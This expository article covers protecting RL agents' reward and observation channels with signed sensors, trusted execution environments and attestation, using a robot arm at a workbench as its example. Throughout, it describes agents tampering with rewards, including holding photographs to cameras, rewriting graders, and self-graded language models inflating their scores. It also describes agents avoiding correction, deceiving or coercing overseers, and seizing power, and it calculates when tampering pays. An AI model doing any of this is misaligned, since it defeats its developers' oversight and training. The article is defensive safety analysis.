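# Hardware protection for the rewards and observations of AI agents

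## Reward and observation channels, and the hardware meant to protect them

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, receives observations of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Training an agent to sort parts or repair software therefore requires a way to send it observations and a way to turn the results of its work into a score. Hardware protection for rewards and observations secures both flows of data with tools from computer security, chiefly sensors that sign their data and processors that can show a remote party which program they have loaded. The aim is to ensure that the agent can get a high score only by doing the task.

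Standard reinforcement learning theory defines the computation of the reward as outside the agent's control. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts everything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensing hardware. It also includes the computation of the reward, which must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily" because it defines the task. The chapter describes the environment with a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r. An action can therefore influence both the state and the reward. The function does not distinguish an action that earns r = 1 by finishing the task from one that earns r = 1 by disturbing a sensor.

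On a real machine, someone has to build the line that the theory assumes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to come from a physical part such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could tamper with that part. The paper calls this wireheading. A newer term is reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task the reward should measure.

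An agent's observation channel is the whole path from an event in the world to the data the agent receives about it. Its reward channel is the whole path from an event to the number that trains or scores the agent. Both paths run through lenses, cables, memory chips and sometimes people, all of which are part of the world the agent acts on.

### A robot arm, a camera and a tray

For example, an agent might control a robot arm at a workbench that has to pick up a metal part and put it in a tray. A camera overlooks the tray, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the camera shows a part in the tray and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto's chapter has nearly the same example, and researchers train real robots this way. *PAKT* (2026) describes a robot that learns four assembly tasks, including peg insertion, from the output of a small image classifier. The classifier gives each camera image a score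 between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.85.

Between the part and the training of the agent lie six links.

The scene is the physical arrangement of part, tray, arm and lighting. The task can look finished when it is not. For example, a part on the bench behind the tray, in line with the camera, may appear to be inside the tray. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a method for predicting rewards from images and acknowledges that such predictions get worse when something blocks the view. The method attaches a measure of confidence to each predicted reward.

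The light sensor, a chip behind the lens, turns light into electrical signals. If the arm holds a photograph of a full tray in front of the lens, the chip works correctly but the reward is false. Security researchers call this spoofing, which means feeding a genuine sensor a false physical signal.

The digitised frame is the grid of numbers that the camera's electronics and built-in software make from those signals. Corrupted camera software could replace the pixels of an empty tray with those of a full one.

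The transport is the cables, networks and computers that carry the frame onward. A program along the way could replace today's frame with one from yesterday, when a part was actually in the tray.

The grader is the program, model or person that turns evidence about the agent's work into a reward. It may misjudge even an accurate frame. In the real-robot experiments of *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a reward model called Robo-Reward struggled to tell near-successes from actual successes.

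In the training update, the training program uses the reward to change the agent's parameters. A process with access to the memory of the computer running that program could overwrite a reward of 0 with a 1 after the grader has finished. The reward would then be false even though the five earlier links had worked correctly.

The observation channel shares most of this route. The arm's view of the bench may come from the same camera, over the same cable, before going to the agent instead of the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), all the success detectors run on the robot's own observation stream, so the experimenters need no extra instruments. When the task is to grasp an object, for instance, the detector reports success once the gripper is closed and the object has been detected in five consecutive frames. This arrangement is less secure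 because one false image can mislead both the agent and the grader, and there is no second instrument to check it against.

### What the security tools establish

Security engineers want a message, such as a camera frame, to have three properties. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since a stated point, for example when the camera produced the frame. Authenticity means that the data come from the source named on them, in this case the camera. Freshness means that the message is new and not a replay of an old one. Yesterday's frame of the full tray has integrity and authenticity but not freshness. The photograph in front of the lens is a worse problem, because the resulting frame has all three properties. These properties describe the message and don't establish whether the scene was what it seemed.

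A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size using a public formula. Changing a single pixel of a frame produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash for the functions in current use. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same file by comparing hashes. A hash alone doesn't prove where a file came from, since anyone can compute it.

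A digital signature provides authenticity. The owner signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. A signed reading is sensor data signed with a key inside the sensor. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes the limit of such devices. It explains that a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys and signs with them, cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives are correct.

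A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that prevents outsiders from reading or altering data in use and from altering the code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and keys, and that cloud companies offer them under the name confidential computing. TEEs mainly work by encrypting memory. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the processor decrypts data as it reads them from memory, the isolated program works on them, and the hardware encrypts them again on the way out. A grader inside a TEE could keep scoring frames correctly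 even if an intruder controlled the operating system.

In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded, and this statement can be checked from afar. It contains a code measurement, a hash of the code and its configuration. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value that the verifier's owner has told it to accept. The verifier is distinct from the grader, which judges the agent's work. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, stresses that attestation proves which code the hardware loaded, but not whether that code is correct. A grader that mistakes photographs for parts would therefore still pass attestation.

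Any chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a component or key that users trust without checking. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so an outside party, typically the manufacturer, must vouch for them. They also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Users trust a root of trust whether or not it is trustworthy. In AMD's design, the signing key derives from fuses that the factory sets in the chip, and Asad and colleagues accept that users thereby exchange trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

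The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. ANSSI counts a component as part of it if a bug there could endanger the security of the whole system. A TEE is attractive because it removes the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) from this set. For the robot arm, the set still includes the camera's electronics and software, the processor, the grading program and its classifier, and the verifier and its list of reference values.

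### Accepting only signed and attested rewards

These tools could be combined to protect the workbench. The camera signs each frame at the source. A grader inside a TEE checks that signature and the frame's freshness, computes the reward, and signs it. The training program accepts a reward only if it carries a valid signature from hardware whose attestation matches the reference value.

The proposal has two merits. An intruder who had taken over the network and the grader's operating system could not forge a reward without breaking the cryptography or the hardware, though they could still stop rewards from arriving, since TEEs do not guarantee availability. The rule would also let engineers test the textbook's assumption that the agent cannot change how its reward is computed. Amodei and colleagues had already listed isolating the agent from its reward signal as a possible defence, but warned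 that careful engineering of this sort would not catch every bug. The case for using hardware comes from the Consortium, which argues that protection belongs as low as possible because a breach in any layer of a computer can undermine the layers above it.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for language models, a scoring service that returns each reward with a cryptographic proof of how the service computed it. The proof ties the score to one request, one registered set of model weights and one numerical configuration. By contrast, a more ordinary proof, which covered the computation but not its context, stayed valid when the researchers substituted details of the service in six different ways. In the workbench example, the same error would give the robot a reward correctly computed for somebody else's tray. Producing a complete proof took between 49.8 and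 206.1 seconds for models of one to eight billion parameters, and checking one took between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds, so the researchers recommend the method for later audits and payments. A robot that learns from a reward at every step needs something faster, which is a reason to prefer TEEs. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes work that uses TEEs as a less computationally demanding substitute for related mathematical proofs.

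Liao and colleagues also note that their proof starts from numbers already derived from the text and does not cover the conversion of raw text into those numbers. The problem is more serious for the camera, because the scene it records has no digital signature. The table lists what the proposal adds at each link and which people and keys the link still depends on.

| Link | Protection under the proposal | People and keys behind it |
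|---|---|---|
| Scene | None | The staff who arrange the bench, the lights and the camera; no keys |
| Light sensor | None | The sensor's maker and the technician who installs it; no keys |
| Digitised frame | Signature inside the camera | The camera's maker, who writes its software; the camera's private key |
| Transport | Checks of signature and freshness | Network and system administrators, who can block frames but not forge them; the camera's public key |
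| Grader | TEE and remote attestation | The processor's maker, the grader's authors, and the person who sets the reference value; the processor's attestation key |
| Training update | Refusal of rewards without valid signatures | The engineers who run the training and choose which public keys it accepts |

Refusing unsigned rewards does not stop a process from overwriting a reward after the training program has accepted it. Engineers would have to either run the training update in protected hardware as well or trust the training computer.

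### The agent as the suspect

The designers of these tools had other attackers in mind. The Consortium's list of unauthorised parties includes other applications on the machine, its operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, and anyone with physical access, including the owner. ANSSI considers four attackers: another customer on the same computer, a malicious administrator, a person with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Liao and colleagues worry that the company running the scoring service might secretly use a cheaper model to save money. They don't claim that the reward model itself is good. The nearest precedent for the robot arm is in *RFC 9397*, a standards document by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues on managing the software inside TEEs. It mentions games consoles, where the concern is cheating.

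In the workbench example, the potential attacker is the agent being trained. Unlike an intruder, who has to break in, the agent is supposed to affect what the grader sees, since its job is to move the part in front of the camera. Asad and colleagues note that if the program inside AMD's TEE has a flaw, an attacker who can send it malicious input through legitimate channels can exploit that flaw. The agent has such a channel from the start of training.

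Much of the protection still carries over, because a signature resists forgery no matter who the forger is. An agent that can run programs on the grader's computer is like ANSSI's other customer, and if it gained full control of the operating system, it would be like the malicious administrator. ANSSI judges confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Sources disagree more sharply about physical access. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI systems, repeats a claim by the firm Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against it. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. ANSSI's account deserves more weight because it rests on the vendors' own stated targets, and Asad and colleagues, who work for a company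 in the business, also put invasive physical attacks out of scope.

How much the hardware can do therefore depends on what the agent can reach, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

A software-confined agent acts only through files, programs and network messages. Coding agents are the usual example, and a simulated version of the robot arm would be another. Developers already guard against cheating by these agents. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, reports that agents used shortcuts that exposed grading information, and it now leaves control of network access to a component that the agent cannot modify. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a theorem-proving task in which the agent's submission switched off a check the grader depended on and collected the full reward of 1.00, even though the grader ran in isolation. On a real workbench, a software-confined agent might attack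 the camera's software, the transport, the grader or the training update, but it could not reach the scene or the light sensor.

A physically acting agent can do all of this and also move objects. The robot arm, which is at this level, can lean the part against the outside of the tray, hold up the photograph, or knock the camera askew. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that covers messes with material it cannot see through. Agents at this level differ greatly in what they can reach. An arm on a fixed mount can touch only the bench, but a mobile robot might get to the computer that holds the grader, which would make it a physical attacker in ANSSI's sense.

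An agent that influences people might also deceive or persuade those who run the system, or offer them something they want. Sometimes a person is the grader. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* presents its automatic success detector as a replacement for a reward that a human gives by pressing a key. Amodei and colleagues warned that a human in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The people who hold cryptographic keys are exposed in the same way. If an agent persuaded the responsible engineer to approve a more lenient grader, the new reference value would be official, and every later signature and attestation would pass.

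## Why an agent might tamper, and what protection changes

In the simplest case, an agent plans by predicting the reward from each course of action and choosing the one with the highest. If an agent controlling a robot arm predicts a reward of 1 from holding a photograph in front of its camera and less than 1 from trying to grasp the part, it will hold up the photograph. An agent that doesn't plan can learn to do the same, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. Neither case requires a bug in the agent or any ill will. Hardware can make some of the routes to a false reward harder to use, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use them.

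### Learning from a reward that may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, by giving every state two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what the designers intend for state s. The observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

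R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In states where the reward channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the state where the arm holds up the photograph, the true reward is 0 and C_s turns it into 1. The paper's example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The model treats software bugs, faulty sensors, badly chosen rewards and deliberate hijacking alike, because only the difference between the true and observed rewards matters.

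The researchers measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an ideal agent that knows exactly which world it is in. Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. For example, a policy that earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world earns 20 in its mirror. More data can't help the robot arm tell whether the tray is the real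 task and the photograph a false reward, or the reverse, because both explanations fit everything it has seen equally well.

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between the two rewards. In practice, an assumption about the corruption function has to come from outside, and security hardware is one way to justify it. For instance, a signature made inside the camera rules out corruption functions that alter frames on the network, but not those that alter the scene.

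Weak assumptions about corruption are not enough to guarantee that an agent performs well. Suppose the designers know that certain states are safe from corruption and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Suppose also that the agent can reach every state and that many states have a high true reward. The paper shows that an agent that maximises observed reward can still suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The same holds for an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it chooses the observed reward that seems most promising, which may come from a corrupt state. Protecting the reward channel is therefore useful even when an agent has no inclination to tamper.

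The difficulty comes from what the paper calls self-observation. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a state that inflates its own reward. The remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. The house robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. With such feedback, and with every state reachable, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

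- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q different states.

The number 2q comes from majority voting. If at most two states give false reports (q = 2), five reports are enough, because at least three are true and true reports agree. Four reports could split two against two. The observers in this theorem are situations the agent can be in, not people or cameras. The 2017 paper suggests the laboratory as a safe state, because the designers have made it virtually certain that no corruption occurs there.

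An attested grader with a signed camera in a locked room is an attempt to build such a state. Engineers could also apply the voting rule by pointing five cameras at the tray and assuming that no more than two will ever be wrong. That assumption needs justification, because five cameras of the same model share any software bugs, and a well-placed photograph might fool several at once. The researchers consider the limit on corrupt states plausible for faulty sensors, but caution that mistakes by human evaluators probably need different assumptions, since a person may misjudge the same thing in every situation.

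### Changing the grader, its inputs or its teachers

Whether an agent can learn the truth is a separate question from whether it gains by interfering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines the second question using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decisions and the rewards it maximises. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The diagrams can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

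The paper's running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds only. The program pays

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

and the agent can switch each θ between −1 and +1 by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary agent that plans optimally sets both to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. This is reward function tampering: the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or that program's output. At the workbench it would mean lowering the score at which the classifier reports a part in the tray, or overwriting a 0 in memory. The theorem-proving submission in *BenchShield* that switched off one of the grader's checks belongs here too.

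Input tampering changes what the program receives but leaves the program itself unchanged. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which the paper compares to taping little pictures to a camera lens. The agent then walks to the goal area and collects the reward for them. A replaced frame and a photograph at the workbench are both input tampering. The paper defines input tampering by the relation between the data and the task-relevant features of the world, so that the definition covers cases like the photograph, where the camera works correctly.

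An agent tampers with feedback when it influences how people train or correct its reward function. In the grid, the program at first mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it when the agent passes by, but the agent can prevent the correction by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward function tampering, since the reward function ends up wrong either way. The difference matters for hardware because a TEE can stop a process from rewriting the grader, but it can't stop a misled engineer from approving a bad correction. If the engineer never makes a correction, the TEE has nothing to check.

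The paper does not count gaming a badly designed reward as tampering. An agent games a reward when it reaches a state that the designers wrongly scored highly, without interfering with the scoring process. For example, if the classifier rewards a part that hangs half out of the tray, the arm can exploit this even if every signature and attestation is valid.

Everitt and colleagues expect an agent to have a stronger incentive to tamper when it and the grader use separate cameras. If they share observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them for its own work. A second camera lets engineers check one view against the other, but it also lets the arm blind the grader's camera without losing its own view of the bench.

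### Why a capable agent might run the experiment

These diagrams show what would increase an agent's reward, but not whether the agent would discover it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would. Their central point is that an agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they like some state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

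In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every past reward matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent works to maximise the number the camera reads.

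The argument so far needs four assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its surroundings work, including where its rewards come from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when an experiment is worth running. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the box is what counts. And the experiment must risk little reward whichever hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues also predict a catastrophe in which the agent takes all available energy to guard its camera. This prediction further assumes that an agent could in principle gain that much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

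Hardware mainly affects the assumption that experiments take little effort. If the camera stands behind glass and an alarm stops the arm whenever something blocks the view, a trial with the photograph takes more than a few seconds of work. Signatures don't help the agent tell the hypotheses apart, because a signed frame is still a message. They may only lead it to the hypothesis that a valid signature is what counts. The assumption about bias seems the most open to dispute, since designers choose how an agent learns and might be able to build in such a bias. The assumption about hypotheses is also a strong one, because the robots that learn assembly from an image classifier don't understand their own wiring nearly as well as a person would.

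### An experiment with self-graded language models

Tampering doesn't require such sophistication when an agent can easily reach its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control of their own reward and observed the effects of training. They first proved a condition under which manipulating the reward beats doing the task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action that always yields 1 is available in every state, and honest actions yield at most r_task, which is less than 1. The manipulating action is then better in every state by at least 1 − r_task, however heavily the agent discounts the future, because it earns the maximum now and leaves the maximum available later.

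The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward came from an external check of the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward. Since Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

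On the summary task, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task and also learn to inflate its grades.

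The figure of 0.92 overstates the effect of control over the reward. In the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, inflation on summaries was already about 0.55, which leaves a difference of roughly 0.37. Part of that baseline may come from the measure of accuracy. Summaries were scored with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a decent summary in different words can score low. The comparison between conditions is therefore more convincing than the absolute numbers. The setup also had no barrier to tampering, because the models simply wrote down their reward. The experiment shows that models learn to exploit an unprotected reward, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the reward is protected.

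### An illustration: when tampering pays

The lemma assumes that manipulation always succeeds, but protection is meant to make it fail. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns a fraction r of the maximum reward, while an attempt to tamper earns the maximum with probability p and otherwise nothing. The expected reward from tampering is then p times the maximum, so tampering has a higher expected reward than honest work when p exceeds r.

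For an easy task, such as moving a part that the arm nearly always grasps, r might be 0.95. Tampering then gives the agent more reward on average only if it succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time, so protection that stops one attempt in ten is enough. For a hard task with r = 0.2, about the reward Llama got for its summaries under external grading, tampering is the better option if it works more than one time in five, so protection has to stop at least 80 per cent of attempts. Harder tasks need stronger protection, and people tend to want advanced agents for the hard ones. Africa and Ting suspect that, similarly, manipulation looked better in their ambiguous task because the expected reward for honest work was lower.

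Hardware protection changes p but not r or the maximum reward. The motive to tamper therefore remains, and tampering can become worthwhile again whenever somebody discovers a new weakness or assigns a harder task. If engineers reduce p from 0.5 to 0.3, the agent's best choice stays the same for both tasks. Tampering was already a bad bet at r = 0.95, and it is still a good one at r = 0.2.

The calculation is also too kind to the defender, because it treats a success as worth a single reward. An agent that gains lasting control of the grader collects the maximum from then on. Suppose that 1,000 rewards remain, that a success secures all of them, and that a failure costs only the current one, after which the agent returns to honest work. With N rewards remaining, an attempt pays when

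p > r / (N − (N − 1)r)

| Honest reward r | Threshold for p if success yields one reward | Threshold for p if success yields 1,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | about 0.00025 |

For the hard task, a one in 4,000 chance of success is now enough to make tampering worthwhile. Two kinds of protection raise these thresholds. Freshness checks and repeated attestation can limit how long a successful attack lasts, so that one forged reward doesn't lead to more. An alarm that stops training after a failed attempt makes failure worse for the agent. Both may be more useful than another small reduction in p.

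Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will protect it indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. In the illustration, p rises slowly as the agent improves. The agent's honest reward on a given task probably rises too, but that helps only until someone gives it a harder task.

### Designs that aim to remove the motive

Another approach is to build an agent that gains nothing from tampering, even when the tampering succeeds. The oldest way to do this is to have the agent judge plans by its current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. An ordinary agent at time k adds up the rewards that its future reward functions will give, R(S_t; Θ_t). The redesigned agent predicts the same future states but scores them with its current function,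 R(S_t; Θ_k). If the arm evaluates a plan to lower the classifier's threshold, it predicts an image of an empty tray and scores that image by the current threshold, so the expected reward is 0.

Such an agent may resist correction. If it takes into account that a new reward function will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the present one, even if that one contains mistakes. In the grid with the faulty program, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant plans as though its present reward function will govern all its future actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

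The result for this variant assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Remote attestation may conflict with the privacy assumption because it is meant to make people outside react when the grader's code changes. An agent might therefore gain something by changing the code to provoke a reaction, such as a pause in training.

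Judging outcomes by the current reward function also doesn't stop the agent from using the photograph, because that function would score the predicted image of a full tray as a success. The paper addresses this problem by computing rewards from the agent's own beliefs about the state of the world. An agent holding a photograph in front of a lens presumably represents that fact somewhere. The design assumes that the reward function can read these representations correctly, and that the observations contain enough information to show whether the task is done. Trustworthy sensor data would help with the second assumption, but reading the representations of large neural networks correctly is an unsolved problem.

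For human feedback, the paper considers agents that treat the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and what people tell them as evidence about it. Such an agent would defeat its own purpose by falsifying the evidence. This approach works only if the designers correctly specify how feedback relates to what people want, and the usual models don't account for feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent also still has a motive to get more information, and the researchers mention that it might interrogate the user by force.

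Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, breaks the link between an action and the feedback it can corrupt. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and the answer changes only the probability of the action it asked about. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback so that every answer is favourable, the credit goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average tampering gains nothing over its alternatives. This works only if the overseer can judge an action in advance, including its long-term effects, and if the corruption does not depend on which action the agent asks about. If the agent could make the overseer approve specifically of tampering, it would again have a reason to tamper.

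In Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning (2021), the agent chooses its actions using a deliberately unrealistic model of the world. Designers edit the agent's learned model, for example so that nobody can change the reward function through the operators' terminal. The agent works out the best action in this edited world and performs it in the real one. Interfering with the terminal achieves nothing in the edited world, so the agent has no reason to plan it. To make the edit, designers must be able to find the terminal in the learned model, which is easier in a hand-built planner than in a large neural network. Another drawback is that the agent will not try to protect the terminal from accidents, because it plans as if the terminal cannot change.

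Another approach leaves the motive in place but weakens the search for the best option. The 2017 paper analyses quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds some level. If only 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, many states are good, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step, whereas the regret of both agents in the earlier theorem could come close to 1. The bound depends on corrupt states being rare. The paper describes its general version of the method as impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

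### Whether trained agents want reward at all

Most of these designs change a formula the agent plans with. Large neural networks contain no such formula that an engineer could edit, which leads to an objection to the whole analysis. In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in practice is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters, and that a trained network need not represent reward or pursue it. Training on the tray task strengthens whatever computations led to a part being in the tray. The resulting agent might be disposed to put parts in trays and would pass up the photograph even if it understood the trick, much as a person may decline an addictive drug they know would be pleasant.

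The objection is a good argument against inferring that an agent wants reward because it was trained on reward, but it is a weaker reason to leave the reward channel unprotected. An agent needn't value reward for its own sake to behave as Cohen and colleagues predict. If it has learned to revise its idea of success according to the rewards it receives, and then pursues success, it will pursue whatever brings reward, whatever its underlying reason. An agent with quite different goals may also want to control the reward channel, because the next training update could change those goals. And the models that Africa and Ting trained inflated their grades because training rewarded high grades, which we can say without assuming that the models wanted reward.

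Turner's account makes the timing of protection more important. If training strengthens only what the agent has tried and been rewarded for, an arm whose early attempts at tampering all fail may never acquire a tendency to tamper. Hardware would then help prevent that tendency from forming, as well as lowering p for an agent that is already looking for ways to tamper. One early success could instill the tendency, which is a reason to have the protection in place from the first day of training. It is uncertain how far this holds for highly capable models, since they might work out the value of tampering without ever having tried it.

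### Proposals that accept the motive

Some proposals instead use an AI's desire for reward to control it. In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to receive cryptographic reward tokens. These are secret numbers that its makers generate before they build the AI, and they design its motivation system to recognise them. The makers store the numbers securely, hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and can destroy them quickly if it tries to seize them.

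Under the scheme, only a list of numbers needs guarding, instead of a whole reward channel. Its p becomes the chance of breaking a cipher or robbing a vault, and the threat to destroy the tokens gives the agent something to lose if a robbery fails. Two familiar problems remain. Some program has to check the tokens, and an agent that could alter this program might make it accept worthless numbers as genuine, unless the agent judged that plan by its current goal. Someone also has to decide when the agent has earned a token. That person relies on the same cameras and reports as any other grader, so a photograph of a full tray could earn a genuine token. The AI must also expect its makers to keep rewarding it, or it has little reason to cooperate.

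Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, examines a simpler version in his post *Reward Button Alignment* (2025). A person holds a button that delivers reward, and training leads the AI to want the button pressed. The person then offers to press it in return for useful work. Byrnes thinks training could plausibly produce this desire, since a button press is a simple, noticeable event that reliably comes just before the reward. In that respect, he is more optimistic than many about getting an AI to want what its designers intended.

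He still thinks it is a bad plan for powerful AI. A system that wants the button pressed would do even better by taking the button and removing anyone who might take it back. Until the system can do that, the scheme may produce useful work, if the person can check the work before pressing. Engineers could put the button in a sealed case, sign its signal and attest the computer that receives it. But the person who presses the button would still have to read what the AI writes, and the AI could deceive or persuade them.

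## Signing readings at the sensor

The frame that leaves the camera is the earliest digital evidence of what happened at the workbench. A signature protects that frame only after signing, so the signature's strength depends on what it covers and on how much hardware and software the frame passes through first.

### What goes into a signed reading

The protocol starts in the factory, where the camera generates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key. The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a short document signed with the manufacturer's own key, which states that this public key belongs to a genuine camera with a particular serial number. The grader needs only the manufacturer's public key to check the certificate of any camera from that company. When a technician mounts the camera over the tray, the engineers record its serial number as the one to accept for that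 bench.

A mass-market phone, the iPhone 18 Pro, now works in much this way. In a camera mode called Apple Reference Image, its image sensor signs its own pixels (Apple, 2026). *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports that each sensor creates its key pair during manufacture, and Apple retrieves and certifies the public key. Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone. This pairing should stop anyone from removing a genuine sensor and using it elsewhere to pass off fake photos, according to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*.

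For the workbench, the camera would assemble a message m with five fields and sign its hash:

m = (device identity, frame, counter, time, challenge)

σ = Sign_sk(H(m))

Here H is a cryptographic hash, sk is the camera's private key, and σ is the signature sent with the message. The challenge is a long random number that the grader picks and sends to the camera before each attempt at the task. The camera signs the hash instead of the whole message because the hash is short.

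| Field | Attack it stops | What the grader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Altering pixels after signing | Recompute the hash and check the signature |
| Device identity | Substituting another genuine camera, such as one above a tray that is always full | Know which camera belongs to which bench |
| Counter | Reordering frames or silently leaving some out | Reject repeats and gaps |
| Time | Holding a frame back and delivering it late | Compare the time with a clock the agent cannot set |
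| Challenge | Replaying a frame from an earlier attempt | Choose an unpredictable number and use it once |

Suppose the arm begins an attempt, the grader sends a fresh challenge, and seconds later frame 4,812 arrives. The grader checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked it. It compares the serial number with the one on record for this bench. It then hashes the message and checks the signature with the camera's public key. The challenge must match the one the grader sent, the previous frame must have been number 4,811, and the timestamp must be within, say, a fifth of a second of the grader's own clock. If every check passes, the classifier processes the picture.

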